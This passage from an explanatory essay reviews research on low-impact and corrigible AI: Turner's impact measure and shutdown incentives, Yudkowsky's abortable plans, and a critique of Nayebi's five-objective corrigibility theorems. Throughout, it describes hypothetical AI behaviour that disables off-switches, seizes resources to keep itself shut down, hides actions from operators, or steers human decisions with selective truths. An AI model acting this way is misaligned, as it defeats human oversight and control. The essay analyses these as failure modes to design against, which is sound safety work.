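They report no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method of computing inaction rollouts assumed a deterministic environment and this one was stochastic. The pattern does not hold in another off-switch grid, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. So the result depends both on how the simulator represents shutdown and on whether the measure counts gains. Outside a simulator, a designer would have to decide what an inactive robot can still "attain".

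*Towards a New Impact Measure* considers an agent that is unsure whether anyone will switch it off. Suppose its auxiliary rewards are worth 10 in total while it is on and 0 once it is off.

| Chance of shutdown | Expected total if it does nothing | Change if it disables the switch | Change if it shuts itself down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The agent is penalized for moving away from whatever it expected to happen, so the penalty discourages it from causing its own shutdown as well as from preventing it. When shutdown is unlikely, disabling the switch brings a smaller penalty but also a smaller gain. If staying on is worth 1 in task value, disabling the switch gains 0.2 in the first row and 0.9 in the second. Because the gain and the penalty shrink together, any penalty weight above 0.1 is enough to deter the agent in both rows.

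If the agent expects to stay on and then sees someone reach for the switch, the stepwise baseline changes to match its new expectation that doing nothing will lead to shutdown. Resisting would then incur almost the full penalty.

Turner proves that the agent will accept shutdown whenever the weighted penalty for preventing it exceeds the extra task value from staying on. Task value is at most 1, so a weighted penalty above 1 is always enough. This guarantee is useful but covers only the agent itself, and an independent helper could continue the task after the agent is off.

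He also hopes that such an agent will avoid anything its operators might dislike, since bad behaviour would change the chance of shutdown. He concedes that it would still do small bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out. The hope is weak because an agent can keep the chance of shutdown steady by hiding what it does.

### Plans that operators can stop halfway

Obeying a shutdown order can do damage if the AI is halfway through a job. Suppose a robot has to replace a rotten post under a porch roof. It could hold up the roof with one arm while it swaps the posts, or it could first put in a temporary prop.

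| Plan | Impact if finished | Impact if the power is cut halfway | Impact if operators order it to abort halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold up the roof | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Put in a prop first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A score for the finished plan doesn't distinguish between the two. Cutting the power partway through brings the roof down under the first plan but not the second. An order to abort is safe under both, because the robot keeps running long enough to put the old post back.

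Yudkowsky calls a plan *abortable* if operators can switch to a prepared abort plan at any point, and the part already done plus the abort plan has little impact. As a formula, the score to keep low is

the maximum over k of R(the first k steps, followed by the abort plan)

In his example, an AI that uses self-replicating machines to paint a car pink would give every machine a quiet self-destruct button. This addresses the helper problem because operators could stop the machines as well as the AI that made them. The abort plan still has to work on machines that have copied themselves many times.

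*Towards a New Impact Measure* sets a stricter requirement called shutdown safety, under which a plan should score badly if disabling the agent partway through would have a large impact. Attainable utility with inaction rollouts partly meets this requirement, because each forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after its latest action. The robot holding up the roof would be penalised because it would foresee the collapse. But in one of Turner's grids, an agent that had to cross the path of a moving dog waited until near the end of its plan to do so, when the forecast no longer included enough idle time for a collision.

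Lindner and colleagues' alternative is to forecast what the agent will actually do next, which would allow more useful plans. But it would also give holding up the roof a low impact score, because the forecast would include the new post. A designer who wants shutdown safety has to keep a forecast in which the agent stops, even though this will discourage jobs that are unsafe to interrupt.

An AI that has been told to shut down also needs a goal that makes it do so safely. A goal worth 1 if the AI is off and stays off, and 0 otherwise, has the same fault as the enchanted broom's goal. Suppose an ordinary shutdown has a 99% chance of lasting, and seizing every power station first raises the chance to 99.99%. Seizing the stations then raises the expected score by 0.0099. If that plan has an impact of 5 and an ordinary shutdown has none, any penalty weight above about 0.002 makes the AI choose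 the ordinary shutdown. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an AI that builds a helper to take apart all the matter in the universe so that nobody can ever switch the original AI back on.

### Choosing what to put to the operators

Operators can correct a plan before it starts if the AI shows them the parts that matter. Yudkowsky's proposal to list a plan's effects by impact score is one way to choose those parts.

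How much this helps depends on how the measure ranks side effects. His ten checkers can look at 440 effects a day, 40 of them in detail. If a plan has 10,000 side effects, one of them catastrophic, and the team picks effects at random, it has a 4.4% chance of looking at the catastrophic one that day. If the measure ranks the catastrophic effect among the top 40, the team checks it in detail. But if the AI submits 20 plans a day, each plan gets only 2 detailed checks and 20 quick ones, so the effect has to be among the plan's top 22 for anyone to look at it.

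These checks are of little use if the measure of impact is bad. In the chemical plant example, a list ordered by mass would put the harmless oxygen above the poison. Yudkowsky also expects that a procedure strong enough to catch every disaster would produce huge numbers of false alarms, since the AI may not know enough to tell them from real disasters. And a list of single effects can hide the harm that thousands of small effects do together.

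### From separate problems to one list

Asking operators works only if the AI is corrigible enough to wait for their answer and describe its plan honestly. The early papers treated these requirements separately from low impact. Soares and colleagues (2015) asked that an AI tolerate shutdown, not deceive its programmers, repair its safety measures or report that they are broken, and preserve these traits in its successors. None of these requirements limits side effects. A year later, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed impact measures and removing an AI's incentives to manipulate its operators as separate research problems.

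Yudkowsky later combined low impact and corrigibility in his story *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. It describes a world whose people plan to build a limited AI in an emergency, using every safeguard they have thought of by then. These safeguards include low impact and, as a separate item, the ability to shut down or abort whatever the AI has started. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* uses "corrigible" in the story's sense, which covers much more than accepting an order to stop.

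In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms argues for a single objective instead. He would train an AI only to defer to human control, with no goals about harmlessness and no moral values. The AI would have no separate objective to limit side effects, so any restraint would have to come from deference itself, perhaps because a wrecked building leaves the operators with less to correct.

### Five objectives in strict priority

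Nayebi keeps low impact as a separate objective but ranks it below obedience. He first proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria in every environment with a shutdown action that earns 0 forever, a way for the agent to replace its reward with a much larger one, and catastrophes that earn positive reward. In such an environment, an agent that maximises reward prefers almost anything to being off, and it prefers tampering with its reward to doing honest work.

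His alternative has five objectives, which he sets out in a game between an assistant and a human. Neither sees the whole situation. The assistant sends a message and then either disables its off-switch and acts, waits for the human's decision, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

The invented weights below meet his conditions when task value lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact above zero is 0.1.

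| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for either other move | 34 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the off-switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in auxiliary values, compared with doing nothing | 21 |
| Task | From −1 to 1 | 1 |

An assistant that acts without waiting loses 68 points on deference. The most it could gain elsewhere is 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 2 on the task, or 67 in total, so waiting always scores higher. Likewise, an assistant with an impact of 0.1 loses 2.1 points, more than any difference in task value. Nayebi's first theorem generalises this arithmetic to show that the best policy in a single round waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, has an impact of 0, and does as well at the task as those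 limits allow. The result doesn't depend on how rational the human is or on what each side knows.

The low-impact objective covers a gap left by truthfulness, since a true message can lead to an irreversible action by omitting the one fact that would have made the human refuse. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi suggests two auxiliary values that bear directly on corrigibility. One is the chance that someone will press the off-switch at the next step. Because the penalty counts changes in both directions, the assistant has no reason to talk the human into or out of shutting it down. The other is whether the assistant's objectives and weights stay the same.

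In the first version, the null action left the world exactly as it was, so a change made by somebody else could count as the assistant's impact. The published version also fixes this problem by using stepwise inaction, so the baseline includes any correction the operators would have made anyway.

### What the theorems assume

The proof of the first theorem replaces any message that leads to some impact with a true message that leads to none, but the game doesn't guarantee that such a message exists. Suppose the human approves a painting job that uses up some paint, and one auxiliary value falls. The job then has an impact above zero, however the assistant describes it. If a refusal would have had less impact, the assistant scores higher by choosing true statements that make the human refuse. Strict priority acts here like a very large weight on impact. One remedy Nayebi suggests is to ignore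 all impact below a threshold, but this brings back the problem of where to set it.

Nayebi's five objectives still add up to one number, and he credits the gaps between their weights with avoiding the impossibility result. But the single-round game also leaves out the hardest part of that result, because none of the assistant's three moves lets it replace its own reward.

A second theorem allows for errors in planning and in estimating the objectives. The chance of failure is at most

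ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Here ε is the planning error plus four times the largest estimation error, and the Δs are the margins by which waiting, honesty and low impact outscore their alternatives. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, and the bracket is about 11. An ε of 0.01 then allows up to an 11% chance of failure, and at an ε of 0.1 the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Larger weights would widen the margins but also magnify errors in the safety scores. The abstract describes objectives learned to a given *average* squared error, whereas the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible history. That is much harder to establish for a trained system, which may be accurate on average but badly wrong in an unusual case.

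The third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to assistants that create helpers, provided every helper inherits the same five objectives. It also requires each margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact can't be larger than that objective's own weight, and the sum of the weights is more than four times that weight, because the three objectives above it weigh more. So γ must be below 1/9, which is a severe condition because each round must then count for less than a ninth as much as the one before.

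The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply it by about 1.1 billion. Another part of the theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is almost completely lost. After 100 rounds without any other failure, that upper bound is 99.5%.

Corrigibility doesn't ensure that people benefit either. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible assistant does harm every time. For a single round, Nayebi rules this out by assuming that the human switches the assistant off whenever that is expected to be better than letting it act, and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average. The first assumption is hard to meet when operators can check only a few hundred effects a day, and the second doesn't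 hold when the assistant is driving a car.

His guarantee of benefit over many rounds requires the worst safe outcome to be worth at least as much as the best possible single step. Under the theorem's definitions, this holds only if every safe outcome is as good as the best possible one, and even then the formula allows no error.

Nayebi's claims have become more modest since the paper's first version in July 2025. That version called the framework "implementable" and named an easy way to estimate each objective in current language models. The published version calls the framework a complete formal solution for the off-switch game, but states that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models.

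Published criticism is scarce. In a comment on Nayebi's *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary posted online, one reader objected to the strict priorities. The reader argued that an agent uncertain about the future can nearly always find an action that slightly improves its expected score on the first objective, so it may never get to the others. The reader thought fixed rules could solve this for deference, switch access and truthfulness, but was worried about low impact.

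Nayebi replied that the first four objectives are tests of a single step. Waiting passes the first test outright, and the impact test compares one action with inaction instead of estimating long-run effects. The reader accepted that the mathematics works, but said the challenge was to build an actual AI that is short-sighted in this way.

The reply answers the objection, but a one-step test misses delayed damage, as with the vase dropped from a tall building, unless the auxiliary values account for later effects. If they do, the assistant again needs the long forecasts that worried the reader.
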